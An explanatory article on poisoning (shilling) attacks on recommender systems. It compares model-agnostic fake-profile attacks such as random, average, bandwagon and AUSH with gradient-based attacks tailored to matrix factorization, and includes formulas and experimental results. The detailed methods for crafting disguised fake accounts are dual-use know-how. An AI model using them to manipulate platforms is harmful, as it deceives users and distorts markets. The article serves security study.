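# Model-agnostic and model-intrinsic poisoning attacks on recommender systems: effectiveness, damage and what they reveal

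## What is a poisoning attack on a recommender, and what are the two kinds?

A recommender system is software that selects, from a catalogue too large to browse, the few items a person is likely to want. The recommenders at YouTube, Netflix, Amazon and Google Play use collaborative filtering, which means that they recommend items to a user based on the recorded behaviour of many users. This behaviour includes ratings, clicks, purchases and viewing histories, and anyone who can open an account can add to the data.

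A poisoning attack takes advantage of this openness. The attacker registers accounts and gives them invented ratings or clicks, which the recommender then learns from along with the real data. The aim may be to promote an item, to demote one, or to make the recommendations worse for everybody. Older papers call the same thing a shilling attack, after the shill who poses as a satisfied customer. *Manipulating Recommender Systems* (Nguyen et al., 2024), a survey of more than thirty published attacks, describes companies that pay many people a small fee per rating to praise the company's products or criticize a competitor's.

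### From a table of ratings to a ranked list

*Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* (Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, 2005) gives a toy example of how an attack works. Readers of an online bookshop rate books from 0 to 1. Alice has rated four books, and the shop has to guess how she would rate Item6, a book that its author, Eve, wants to sell. The table shows four of the example's seven real readers and two of the five accounts that belong to Eve. An empty cell means no rating.

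| | Similarity to Alice | Item6 | Item1 | Item2 | Item3 | Item4 | Item5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | – | ? | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | |
| Eve's account 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | |
| Eve's account 4 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | |
| User3 | 0.97 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | |
| User4 | 0.87 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | | 0.5 |
| User2 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | | 0.2 |
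| User6 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The shop measures similarity to Alice as a correlation over the books that both people have rated. Without Eve's accounts, the reader most like Alice is User3, who gave Eve's book (Item6) a 0.0, so the shop predicts that Alice would dislike it. With Eve's accounts added, the closest match is one that copies Alice's tastes exactly and gives Eve's book a perfect score, so the prediction rises to 1.0. Using the three closest accounts instead of one does not help, because two of the three are Eve's.

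This is a neighbour-based recommender, the oldest of five families that recur in the literature. It predicts a user's rating of an item from the ratings of the most similar users, giving more weight to the more similar ones. A variant compares items instead of users. It finds items with rating patterns similar to Item6's and uses Alice's ratings of those to predict her rating of Item6. Burke and colleagues point out that Eve's five accounts fail against this variant, though a different set of invented ratings succeeds.

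The other four families start from the same table. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2018) describes three of them. A co-visit recommender, also called association-rule-based, counts how often the same people like two items. If many users rate both A and B highly, it recommends B to the next person who likes A.

Matrix factorization assumes that a few hidden factors explain the whole table of ratings. Training gives each user and each item a short list of numbers, called an embedding, chosen so that multiplying a user's list by an item's list approximates the user's known rating of that item. The same multiplication then predicts the ratings missing from the table.

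A graph-based recommender represents users and items as points and draws a line from each user to every item they have rated, with the rating as the line's weight. To recommend items to Alice, it simulates a random walk that starts at her point, follows heavier lines more often, and jumps back to her with a fixed probability at each step. An item's score is the share of time the walk spends there in the long run.

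Deep recommenders use a neural network where matrix factorization simply multiplies embeddings. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Huang, Mu and colleagues, 2021) takes a design called neural matrix factorization as its standard case. One branch multiplies two embeddings, as matrix factorization does. A second branch passes another pair through several layers of artificial neurons, and a final layer combines the outputs of both branches into a score.

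In every family, the recommender's last step is to sort by score the items that the user has not yet rated and display the top K.

### What the attacker adds and what the attacker knows

Each of Eve's accounts is a fake user, an account that the attacker controls and fills with invented ratings or clicks. Item6 is the target item, which the attacker wants recommended more often (a "push" attack) or less often (a "nuke" attack). The other items that a fake user rates are filler items, which make the fake user resemble, or influence, real users. Most research focuses on push attacks. Fang and colleagues treat nuke attacks as a special case of push attacks, since an attacker can lower an item's rank by promoting others above it.

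Attackers are limited in how many items each fake user can rate and how many fake users they can create. Real people rate few items, so a fake user who rates thousands would stand out, and Fang and colleagues allow theirs ten fillers each by default. The number of fake users, expressed as a percentage of real users, is called the attack size. An attack that takes little work on a benchmark may take much more on a large platform at the same percentage. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate in *IndirectAD* that 1% of a service with a million users is 10,000 accounts, and 0.05% is 500. On MovieLens 1M, a public set of film ratings from about 6,000 people that much of this research relies on, 0.05% is three accounts.

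Papers also differ in how much they assume the attacker knows, which they classify as white-box, grey-box or black-box. Roughly, a white-box attacker knows the whole system, a grey-box attacker knows part of it, and a black-box attacker knows neither the model nor its parameters, but papers define these terms differently. For Fang and colleagues, a grey-box attacker knows the algorithm but not its settings, and a black-box attacker does not know the algorithm. In both cases the attacker has the table of ratings, which many sites make public. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives its attacker the real ratings but no knowledge of the model and calls this grey-box, whereas Fang and colleagues call the same situation black-box. Nguyen and colleagues reserve "black-box" for an attacker who also lacks the users' past behaviour, while Mao and colleagues use it for one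 who has some of that data. A success rate "in the black-box setting" therefore means little unless the reader knows what information the attacker had.

### Poisoning compared with tampering after training

Poisoning changes the data a recommender learns from. An attacker can also leave the trained model alone and tamper with its input. In profile pollution, for instance, a malicious web page makes a real user's browser send requests the user never intended, which fill the user's history with items the attacker chose. Fang and colleagues place poisoning at "training time" and profile pollution at "testing time". In Nguyen and colleagues' example of an online marketplace, altering one shopper's browsing history distorts what that shopper sees in the current session, whereas fraudulent purchase records in the training data can distort recommendations for many shoppers over a long period.

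Attackers can also corrupt training without creating fake users. In a federated recommender, where users' own devices do part of the training and send in the results, an attacker who controls a device can send in corrupted updates. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, call this model poisoning, to distinguish it from data poisoning. According to *GuardAgent* (2026), attacks on recommenders built on large language models shift from invented interactions to item descriptions and the prompts that instruct the model. An altered prompt takes effect without retraining.

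### The attacker's problem

Wang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both write data poisoning as one optimisation nested inside another. Let R be the real data, F the false data, and θ the parameters of the victim model, which is the recommender that trains on the two together. Let T be the training loss, which measures how badly the model fits its data. Let A be the attack loss, which falls as the attacker gets closer to the goal. The attacker's problem is then:

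choose F to minimise A(θ(F)),

where θ(F) = the value of θ that minimises T(θ; R + F).

In words, the attacker looks for the false data that will serve the attack best after the recommender has done its ordinary training on real and false data combined. The attacker never touches θ. The only lever is F, and the operator's own training procedure carries its influence into the model. Two limits apply: the fake users may number at most a fraction δ of the real ones, and each may rate at most N items. (Wang and colleagues maximise the attack objective instead of minimising it, which changes only the sign.)

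The second line is almost trivial for a neighbour-based recommender, which has no parameters to fit and "trains" by recomputing similarities. Training can be slow for the other families, and every candidate F would need its own training run in an exact solution. Xie and colleagues put the number of candidates on the order of the catalogue size raised to the power (N × the number of fake users). One of the data sets that Fang and colleagues used has 943 users and 1,682 films, so a 1% attack means nine fake users. With ten fillers each, the formula gives about 10^290 candidates. That is too many to search exhaustively, so every practical attack is an approximation, and the two kinds of attack approximate different parts of the problem.

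### Two kinds of attack

Nguyen and colleagues sort poisoning attacks by whether their design depends on the recommender. A model-agnostic attack is designed without regard to the underlying model or the algorithms that built it, while a model-intrinsic, or tailored, attack is optimised for a specific type of training process. In a model-agnostic attack, the attacker in effect drops the second line of the problem, builds F from general facts about the data, such as which films are popular or what rating each one usually gets, and trusts that most recommenders will respond to it. In a model-intrinsic attack, the attacker keeps that line, fills in a particular model, and works out how a change in F would move the parameters and then the rankings. Nguyen and colleagues list twelve published attacks as model-agnostic and nineteen as model-intrinsic, but other authors classify attacks differently.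 Agate, Lo Re and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Poisoning Attacks on Recommender Systems via PPO*, call an attack "agnostic" even though it learns from a stand-in recommender.

Nguyen and colleagues also claim that model-agnostic attacks typically have limited effectiveness because they ignore the model, while model-intrinsic attacks can do substantial damage because they are fitted to it. They present this as following from the definitions and cite no measurements to support it.

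Fang and colleagues made a narrow version of this claim in 2018. They wrote that attacks that ignore the algorithm often perform below the optimum when the attacker could have known the algorithm, which is close to a truism. *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020) called the performance of earlier, mostly agnostic attacks unsatisfactory, without that condition. In 2021 Huang and colleagues, who distinguish "algorithm-agnostic" from "algorithm-specific" attacks, wrote that the agnostic ones often have limited effectiveness. Each of the three papers introduces a tailored attack and uses the weakness of agnostic attacks to help justify it. But *Spattack* (2025), a paper on federated recommenders, says that attacks designed for particular classes of recommender are generally limited in effectiveness. It also objects that they assume an attacker who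 knows far too much, in some cases the complete history of interactions.

The distinction predates all of these papers. In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, Lam and Riedl (2004) listed six properties for comparing attacks, including "algorithm dependence". They wrote that some attacks exploit a weakness in one algorithm or class of algorithms, while others are more general and can work against a variety. They expected the specific attacks to need fewer resources for the same effect, but also detailed knowledge of the algorithm and its settings. They introduced the claim about resources with the word "intuitively" and had not tested it.

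Lam and Riedl's earlier version compares the effort needed to achieve the same effect, whereas Nguyen and colleagues compare effects without accounting for effort. If the earlier version is right, an agnostic attacker may be able to match a tailored attack by registering more accounts, and "limited effectiveness" would then mean limited effectiveness at a given attack size. Mobasher, Burke and colleagues named two kinds of effort in *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2005). Knowledge cost is the effort of finding out about the system and its users, and execution cost is the effort of putting the fake profiles in place. Tailoring an attack raises its knowledge cost and lowers its execution cost. Which attack takes less effort overall depends on whether accounts or information are harder to get on the platform.

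### Two meanings of damage

"Substantial damage" is also ambiguous, because an attack can have two quite separate effects, and researchers measure them differently.

One is success on the target item. Prediction shift is the average change that the attack causes in the target's predicted rating. For a target item i and a set U of real users, Mobasher and colleagues define it as

Δ(i) = the sum over all u in U of [p′(u, i) − p(u, i)], divided by the number of users in U,

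where p is the prediction before the attack and p′ the prediction after it. For Alice alone, Eve's attack produced a shift of 1.0, the whole length of the scale. A large shift need not change what anyone sees, however. Lam and Riedl observed that on a five-point scale a move from 2 to 3 matters far less than a move from 4 to 5, since an item with a prediction of 3 rarely reaches the top of a list. Most later work therefore uses the hit ratio, HR@K, the share of real users whose top K recommendations include a target item. An HR@10 of 0.01 on a service with a million users means that 10,000 people find the item among their first ten suggestions. Nearly two thirds of the studies that Nguyen and colleagues surveyed report it.

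The other effect is collateral damage, the loss of quality in recommendations of items other than the targets. Researchers often measure it by the change in mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and actual ratings on a held-out sample. If the system produces a ranked list, they can instead check how high the items that users went on to choose appear in it. Early papers already distinguished the two effects, using "stability" for the attacked item's ratings and "robustness" for the performance of the whole system.

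An attack can promote its target items with almost no effect on the recommender's overall accuracy. In Lam and Riedl's experiment, the attack that raised the target films' predicted ratings most, by 1.3 points out of five, increased the mean absolute error by only 0.019. Someone who wants to sell a book gains nothing by spoiling the shop's other recommendations, and a general decline might alert the operator. According to Wang and colleagues, attacks on overall quality are more likely to come from the platform's rivals, and only a small portion of published attacks pursue that goal.

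This makes the survey's wording awkward. Nguyen and colleagues write of damage "to the underlying model", which suggests the second effect. But in their formal model-intrinsic attack, the attacker combines the recommender's ordinary training loss with the attack's own objective, weighted to balance accuracy and impact. An attacker who solves that problem well leaves the model accurate on nearly everything except the target. In that case, a high hit ratio is evidence that the promotion succeeded, but harm to other recommendations must be measured separately.

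## How can an attack work without regard to the recommender's algorithm?

A model-agnostic attack can ignore the algorithm because all five families of recommender learn from co-occurrence, meaning which items appear together in the same person's records. A fake user who rates the target item and twenty fillers adds twenty pairs to the data that link the target to a filler. Every family has some way of applying those links to real users who have rated the fillers.

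A co-visit recommender counts the pairs. In a neighbour-based recommender, similar ratings of the fillers make the fake user a neighbour of real users, just as Eve's accounts were neighbours of Alice. In a graph-based recommender, the fake user links real users to the target. A random walk that starts at Alice can step to a book she has rated, then to a fake user who has also rated it, and then to the target.

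Matrix factorization doesn't use neighbours or paths, so fake users influence it through training, which fits the embeddings to the fake ratings as well as the real ones. If a fake user's ratings of the fillers look like Alice's, training tends to give the two of them similar embeddings. Training also fits the target's embedding to give a high score when multiplied by the fake user's, so it will probably give a high score with Alice's too. Neural recommenders that use embeddings can be affected in the same way.

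The fillers are therefore essential, because an account that rates only the target creates no pairs. The textbook slides *Attacks on collaborative recommender systems* note that mass-producing such accounts does not work against neighbour-based recommenders. The fake profiles have to be in the neighbourhoods of many real users.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that fake data will influence any model that learns from it. This is true, but the influence may be tiny or even work against the attacker's goal.

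### Random, average and bandwagon attacks

O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2002), in *Promoting Recommendations*, argued that researchers had compared the accuracy of collaborative filtering algorithms but not their robustness to malicious users. In early experiments on nearest-neighbour recommenders, they both raised and lowered the predicted ratings of chosen items. According to Mobasher and colleagues, O'Mahony's team built fake users by copying entire real profiles from the database and adding a high rating for the target. This proves that the algorithm is unstable, but a real attacker would rarely have access to the database. In *Recommender Systems* (2005), the same three researchers found that attacks could succeed even when the attacker knew little about the domain.

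Three easier methods became standard, using summary statistics or common knowledge instead of copied profiles. In a push attack, all three give the target the highest possible rating.

| Attack | Which fillers | How the fake user rates them | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Every other item, or a random selection | At random around the average of all ratings in the system | The overall average and spread |
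| Average | Every other item, or a random selection | At random around each item's own average | The average rating of each filler |
| Bandwagon | A few very popular items, plus a random selection | Top marks for the popular items, and the rest as in the random attack | Which items are popular, plus the overall average |

The random attack needs the least information about the system, since anyone can estimate the overall average rating from a sample. Its weakness is that random ratings match a real person's only by chance.

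The average attack does better because most people agree with the consensus to some degree, so a profile that reproduces it will correlate at least weakly with a great many users. The attacker needs to know items' average ratings, but many sites display them, and film ratings are available from public databases. Mobasher and colleagues at first estimated that the attacker would need the average for every item in the catalogue, then found that a small subset of items worked just as well against user-based recommenders. Williams, Bhaumik and colleagues report in *Evaluation of Profile Injection Attacks In Collaborative Recommender Systems* that the random attack, by contrast, usually has to rate every item in the database to have much effect.

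The bandwagon attack exploits the fact that a few best-sellers collect a large share of all ratings. A fake user who rates them will share rated items with almost every customer, and the attacker can identify them without looking at the recommender. Burke and colleagues illustrate this with the bookshop where Eve is trying to sell Item6 to Alice. Eve's fake accounts now rate only Item6 and the three books that the shop's customers rate most often. Alice has rated two of those three, and most of the fake accounts correlate perfectly with her.

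However, this example makes the attack look easier than it would be in practice, because a correlation computed over two books can only be +1 or −1 (or undefined, if either person gave both books the same rating). Burke and colleagues acknowledge that working recommenders require more overlap, so a practical attacker would have to rate a larger set of popular items.

When Mobasher and colleagues tried the attacks on MovieLens data, the bandwagon attack performed about as well as the average attack against a user-based recommender. Both were much weaker against an item-based one. That result led them to design the segment attack to target item-based recommenders.

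### Lam and Riedl's experiment

In 2004, Lam and Riedl had already seen this difference between the two kinds of recommender when they tested the random and average attacks on 999,799 ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 MovieLens users. Their 22 target films had between 0 and 2,654 ratings each. They ran 24 experiments, one for each combination of algorithm (user-user or item-item), type of fake user (RandomBot or AverageBot), aim (push or nuke) and number of bots (25, 50 or 100). The largest attacks used 100 bots, equal to only 1.3% of the number of real users.

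A RandomBot drew its rating for each non-target film from a normal distribution with a mean of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 1.1, which matched the whole data set. An AverageBot used the same standard deviation but centred the distribution on the film's own average. Both gave every target film a 5 when pushing and a 1 when nuking.

Lam and Riedl measured the prediction shift and the expected number of target films among each user's first 40 recommendations. They chose 40 because half of the recommendation searches on MovieLens ended within the first 40 films. The table gives the results for 100 bots.

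| Algorithm | Aim | Bots | Change in predicted rating of targets | Change in top-40 appearances | Rise in mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-user | Push | Random | +0.830 | +1,649% | 0.009 |
| User-user | Push | Average | +1.300 | +1,918% | 0.019 |
| User-user | Nuke | Random | −0.759 | −32% | 0.010 |
| User-user | Nuke | Average | −0.956 | −75% | 0.023 |
| Item-item | Push | Random | +0.069 | +229% | 0.004 |
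| Item-item | Push | Average | +0.471 | +117% | 0.010 |
| Item-item | Nuke | Random | +0.092 | +333% | 0.004 |
| Item-item | Nuke | Average | −0.361 | −71% | 0.014 |

Before the attack, the average user of the user-user system had 0.57 target films in the top 40. Pushing those films with 100 AverageBots raised this to between 11 and 12, more than a quarter of the list. In the item-item system, the same bots raised it from 0.24 to about 0.5. Just 25 AverageBots, a third of one per cent of the users, were enough for an effective attack on the user-user system, with a prediction shift of 1.032.

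The formulas for the two algorithms show why the results differ so much. The user-user prediction for user u and film i is

p(u, i) = r̄(u) + [the sum over v of w(u, v) × (r(v, i) − r̄(v))] / [the sum over v of |w(u, v)|],

where v runs over the 20 people most similar to u who have rated the film, w is the similarity, r is a rating and r̄ is a person's average rating. In words, the algorithm starts from the user's own average and adds the amount by which similar people rated the film above or below theirs. A RandomBot averages about 3.6 and gives the target a 5, so it votes for an increase of 1.4. If bots took all 20 places, a user who also averages 3.6 would get a prediction of 5, the top of the scale.

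The bots easily got those places because only users who have rated a film can be neighbours for it, and 100 bots outnumbered the real raters of 11 of the 22 target films. One of Lam and Riedl's colleagues suspected that a neighbourhood of 20 was too small, so they repeated some experiments with 500 neighbours. The results hardly changed, and the larger neighbourhood was slightly easier to manipulate.

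The item-item prediction is

p(u, i) = [the sum over j of s(i, j) × r(u, j)] / [the sum over j of |s(i, j)|],

where j runs over the 20 films most similar to i among those that the user has rated, and s is the similarity between two films. Every rating in this formula is the user's own. A bot's 5 for the target never enters the prediction directly. All the bots can do is change the similarities, and through them which of the user's own ratings count.

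The effect of an attack thus depends heavily on the algorithm, even when the attack is designed without regard to it. Lam and Riedl concluded that operators should prefer item-item algorithms. A later theoretical and experimental study, *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering*, likewise found that common nearest-neighbour algorithms can be highly susceptible to manipulation, while two other classes, linear and asymptotically linear algorithms, are relatively robust.

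Which of the two attacks works better depends on the algorithm and on the measure. Against the item-item algorithm, pushing AverageBots moved predicted ratings nearly seven times as far as RandomBots did, but produced only about half the increase in top-40 appearances. Going from 25 to 100 AverageBots raised the prediction shift from 0.363 to 0.471 but reduced the gain in appearances from 158% to 117%.

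The effect also depended on the target film. When 100 AverageBots pushed a film against the user-user algorithm, the number of ratings it already had explained most of the variation in how much its recommendations increased (r² = 0.874), and films with few ratings were easier to promote. Lam and Riedl found this worrying because new products start with few ratings and are the ones sellers most want to promote. They saw no such relationship for the item-item algorithm.

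The bots were also less agnostic than the label suggests, because their design took account of how the target algorithms work. Practical versions of both algorithms scale a similarity down when it rests on few shared ratings, and earlier work had shown that fake users with short profiles failed for that reason. Lam and Riedl therefore had each bot rate every film in the catalogue. This made the bots conspicuous, since the average real user had rated 134 films, and Lam and Riedl point out that an operator could have caught them by looking for accounts with unreasonably many ratings. Their figures are best read as what crude fake users can achieve when nobody is looking for them.

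### Why some attempts to bury a film promoted it

The strangest result is in the table's seventh row, where RandomBots that gave the target films the lowest possible rating raised the films' predicted ratings on item-item and made them appear in the top 40 more than four times as often. Lam and Riedl wrote that they were unsure why. In small examples, they had found that an attack on an item-item recommender could push an item for some users while nuking it for others, and they suggested that such a reversal among some users might explain the increase.

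The formula suggests a fuller explanation, though Lam and Riedl did not test it. The item-item algorithm treats two films as similar if the same people rate both above their own average, or both below it. A nuking RandomBot rates the target far below its average and rates other films at random. The target therefore looks similar to any films that happened to get low ratings from the bots, even though they have nothing in common with it. With enough bots, these accidental neighbours start to replace the real ones.

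The prediction then becomes an average of the user's ratings of more or less arbitrary films, which will be close to the user's usual rating. This raises the prediction for most of the targets, since the 21 target films that had any ratings together averaged about 3.1, against 3.6 for the data set as a whole.

If this is right, it should make little difference whether RandomBots rate the target high or low, and the table supports this. They raised the predictions by 0.069 when pushing and by 0.092 when nuking. Nuking should have the larger effect, because a 1 is 2.6 points below a RandomBot's average and a 5 is only 1.4 points above it, so the low rating disturbs the similarities more.

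AverageBots avoid the reversal because their other ratings are consistently above their own average for good films and below it for poor ones. Rating the target 5 therefore associates it with films that most users like, and rating it 1 associates it with films that most users dislike, so the predictions move in the direction the attacker intended.

### Learning to imitate real users

All of these methods draw each rating separately, so a fake user's ratings don't reflect consistent tastes. An AverageBot profile rates items roughly as everyone does on average, without a pattern such as high ratings for horror films and low ratings for musicals. This makes the profiles easier to detect. They also miss whatever a modern recommender learns from people with unusual combinations of preferences.

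From about 2020, researchers tried to fix this by training neural networks to produce the profiles. Nguyen and colleagues' formal definition of a model-agnostic attack fits this approach well. The attacker minimises the squared difference between the real table of ratings and the poisoned one, subject to including the fake ratings. The formula includes neither the recommender nor the target item, so it covers only how to disguise the fake profiles, and the attacker has to promote the item by other means.

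Lin, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles*, present AUSH, a generative adversarial network made up of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces fakes, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real examples.

AUSH picks real users as templates and copies a sample of each one's ratings, unchanged, to serve as fillers. The attacker also chooses a few "selected items" by hand. In the tests on MovieLens 100K, these were the three most frequently rated films in the target's category. A generator uses the fillers to produce ratings for the selected items, and the target always gets the top rating. Each fake profile in those tests had 94 ratings: 90 copied from a real user, three produced by the generator, and the target's top rating. Lin and colleagues injected 50 such profiles into the dataset, which has 943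 real users.

The generator's training loss is the sum of three terms. In these terms, x(j) is the template user's real rating of selected item j (0 if there is no rating), x′(j) is the rating the generator produces, and Q is the highest rating on the scale.

- Reconstruction loss: the sum of (x′(j) − x(j))² over the selected items that the template user rated and a sample of those the user did not. It is small when the generator can infer from the fillers what this person really thought of the selected items.
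- Shilling loss: the sum of (Q − x′(j))² over all the selected items. It is small when the fake user loves every one of them.
- Adversarial loss: log D(real profile) + log(1 − D(fake profile)), averaged over many profiles, where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a profile is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to increase this quantity and the generator to decrease it.

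The first two terms conflict. If a template user gave one of the selected films a 2, the reconstruction loss pushes the fake rating towards 2 while the shilling loss pushes it towards 5. The result is a compromise between a believable rating and one that is useful to the attack.

The shilling loss promotes the target by training the network to create fake users who rate both the target and the selected films highly. This links the target to real fans of those films, who are the most likely to want it. The segment attack follows the same rule, which the shilling loss turns into a training objective. Lin and colleagues show that AUSH becomes the segment attack if all fillers get the lowest rating and all selected items the highest, and that it resembles the bandwagon attack if the selected items are popular. AUSH is model-agnostic because it is trained without using a recommender or checking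 whether the target would be recommended.

Lin and colleagues removed the terms one at a time and attacked an autoencoder. This is a neural recommender that compresses a set of ratings and then reconstructs it, filling in the missing ones. The table shows the HR@10 averaged over ordinary and rarely rated target films. "Fans" are users who had given all the selected films 4 or 5 stars.

| Version | HR@10, all users | HR@10, fans |
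|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.168 | 0.223 |
| Reconstruction and shilling | 0.185 | 0.235 |
| Reconstruction only | 0.144 | 0.145 |
| Adversarial only | 0.088 | 0.064 |

Adding the shilling loss to the reconstruction loss made the attack much stronger among fans, as intended. The discriminator didn't make it stronger, since the version without it scored slightly higher than the full one. The method for choosing fillers, which was set by hand, mattered more. When Lin and colleagues picked fillers by their average rating instead of at random, the full version's hit ratio among all users rose from 0.168 to 0.224.

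The discriminator is meant to make the fake profiles harder to detect, but the evidence that it does is modest. An unsupervised detector caught most of the profiles from the hand-made attacks and did worst against two versions of AUSH, the full one and the one with reconstruction only. The full version was more consistent, whereas the reconstruction-only profiles were easier to catch for some target films than for others.

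Lin and colleagues also compared the distribution of ratings in the fake profiles with that in the real ones. On their main measure of distance, AUSH scored 0.012, the average attack 0.055 and the random attack 0.057. However, AUSH's close match is almost guaranteed, because 90 of every 94 ratings in its profiles are copied from real people. A standard generative adversarial network that generated whole profiles from noise scored 0.113, further from the real data than any of the hand-designed attacks. Its target films never reached anyone's top ten in the autoencoder test.

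Compared with hand-made rules, imitation mainly adds a better disguise and a more realistic link between the target and a particular audience. It also needs more information. The average attack can run on the average ratings that a site displays to everyone, whereas AUSH needs the individual ratings of real users, as did the copied profiles in O'Mahony and colleagues' early work. This makes it hard to accept Lin and colleagues' claim that AUSH requires no more prior knowledge than the older attacks.

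Other imitation attacks soon followed. Nguyen and colleagues describe one that approximates real profiles with a variational autoencoder, a model that generates new examples by sampling from a compressed description of the data. Another attack, GOAT, uses a graph neural network to capture relations among items that the same people have rated.

Even with better imitation, the attack's success still depended on the recommender's algorithm. Lin and colleagues used Amazon ratings of car products to test AUSH, with the same number of fake users, on two versions of the autoencoder. One version reconstructs all of a user's ratings, and the other reconstructs all of an item's ratings. For ordinary target products, AUSH reached an HR@10 of 0.005 on the first and 0.897 on the second.

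## How does an attack exploit a particular training process?

A model-intrinsic attacker uses the equations that the recommender solves in training to calculate in advance how fake ratings will affect a score for the attack's success. The result is a gradient, a list with one number for each fake rating. Each number is the rate at which the score changes as that rating increases. The attacker adjusts the ratings to raise the score, recalculates the gradient, and repeats. Without such a calculation, only a trial of AUSH showed that the attack reached almost nobody through one version of an autoencoder and nearly everybody through another.

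### An example with one factor

In the smallest possible case of matrix factorization, each embedding is a single number. Suppose a real user has a factor of 1 and rates the target 2, while a fake user has a factor of x and rates it 5. Training has to find a factor v for the target such that 1 × v is close to 2 and x × v is close to 5. It also adds a penalty, L × v², known as regularisation, which keeps factors small so that the model does not follow a few ratings too closely. With the two users' factors held fixed, training minimises

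(2 − v)² + (5 − xv)² + Lv²,

and setting the slope to zero gives

v = (2 + 5x) / (1 + L + x²).

For any real user with a factor of 1, the predicted rating of the target is v, so the attacker looks for the x that makes v largest.

| Fake user's factor x | v when L = 1 | v when L = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No fake user | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 1.67 | 0.69 |
| 1.07 | 2.34 (the maximum) | 1.20 |
| 1.87 | 2.06 | 1.34 (the maximum) |
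| 3 | 1.55 | 1.21 |

The formula is a weighted average of three numbers: 2 from the real rating (weight 1), 5/x from the fake rating (weight x²), and 0 from the penalty (weight L). When x is 0.3, the fake rating pulls v towards 16.7, but with a weight of only 0.09. When x is 3, the weight is 9, but the fake rating pulls v only towards 1.67, because that value is enough to predict a rating of 5 from a user with a factor of 3. The best x lies in between, and it rises with L because more weight on the fake rating is needed to offset a larger penalty.

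Training computes x from the fake user's ratings, so the attacker can control it only indirectly, through the fillers. Suppose there is one filler, with a factor of 1, and the penalty on users' factors is also 1. If we ignore the target's own effect on x, a filler rating of r gives x = r/2. When L is 1, the best whole-number rating for the filler is 2, which gives v = 2.33, compared with 1.76 for a rating of 5. When L is 4, the best rating is 4. The best filler rating therefore depends on L, a training setting that users of the site never see.

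The effect of a fake user also depends on how many real people have rated the target. If 100 real users like the first had each rated it 2, the best single fake user would raise v only from 1.98 to 2.01 (with L = 1).

### Li and colleagues' attack on matrix factorization

Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, did this calculation for recommenders of realistic size. They adapted a technique that researchers had used to poison other learners, such as support vector machines. They assumed that the attacker knows all the ratings, the algorithm and its settings. They accepted that this assumption looks extreme, but argued that a security analysis should consider the worst case.

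The recommender learns an embedding u(k) for each real user k, x(f) for each fake user f and v(i) for each item i. It chooses them to minimise

the sum of (rating − user's embedding · item's embedding)² over all known ratings, real and fake,
+ λ_U × the sum of the squares of all the numbers in the users' embeddings
+ λ_V × the sum of the squares of all the numbers in the items' embeddings.

(The paper uses 2λ in place of each λ, which only rescales the settings.) Minimising over both sets of embeddings at once is hard, so alternating minimisation fixes the users' embeddings and solves for the items', then fixes the items' and solves for the users', and repeats these steps until the embeddings settle.

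At that point the slope with respect to every embedding is zero. For item i, this means that

λ_V v(i) = the sum over real raters k of [r(k, i) − u(k)·v(i)] u(k) + the sum over fake raters f of [r(f, i) − x(f)·v(i)] x(f).

This optimality condition links the attacker's ratings to the trained model, since the fake ratings r(f, i) appear on the right and the item's embedding on both sides. Solving for v(i) and differentiating gives the amount by which the embedding moves for each extra point in a fake rating:

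change in v(i) per point = (λ_V I + S(i))⁻¹ x(f).

Here I is the identity matrix, and S(i) is the sum of u(k)u(k)ᵀ and x(f)x(f)ᵀ over everyone who has rated the item. With a single factor, the expression becomes x / (L + 1 + x²), the derivative of the formula in the example. When L is 1 and x is 1.07, it equals 0.34, so each extra point from the fake user adds about a third of a point to the prediction. It is positive whenever x is positive, so a fake user with similar tastes to the real ones should give a pushed item the top rating. S(i) grows with every additional rater, which explains why predictions for widely rated items are hard to change.

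The attacker also needs a score to improve. For promotion or demotion, Li and colleagues use a weighted sum of the target's predicted ratings over all real users. Other versions reward or penalise changes to the remaining predictions. The attack, called projected gradient ascent, then runs as follows:

1. Assign each fake user B items at random and give them random ratings.
2. Train the recommender on the real and fake ratings together.
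3. Use the derivatives to calculate how the score would respond to each fake rating.
4. Move each rating a small step in the direction that improves the score, and cut back any rating that leaves the allowed range. This cutting back is the "projection".
5. Return to step 2 until the ratings stop changing.

The gradient in step 3 is only approximate. Li and colleagues treat the real users' embeddings as unaffected by the fake ratings, and they also hold the fake users' embeddings fixed when they differentiate each item's embedding. As printed, their formulas for alternating minimization therefore connect a filler's fake rating only with that filler's own embedding. In the example, the filler helped because it changed x, and x changed v. The formulas leave out this indirect effect, which matters most to an attacker who wants to promote a single item. The omission matters less to an attacker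 who wants to disturb every prediction, because every item's embedding then counts towards the score.

Assuming that real users' factors stay fixed can also mislead. If the penalties on users' and items' factors are both 1, training without an attack gives both the real user and the target a factor of 1. Suppose a fake user with x fixed at 1.07 then joins. If training refits only the target, the real user's predicted rating for it rises from 1.00 to 2.34. But if training also refits the real user, whose only rating is still a 2, that user's factor falls to 0.67, the target's rises to 2.58, and the prediction settles at 1.74. Users with many ratings would shift much less, because their factors must also fit their other ratings.

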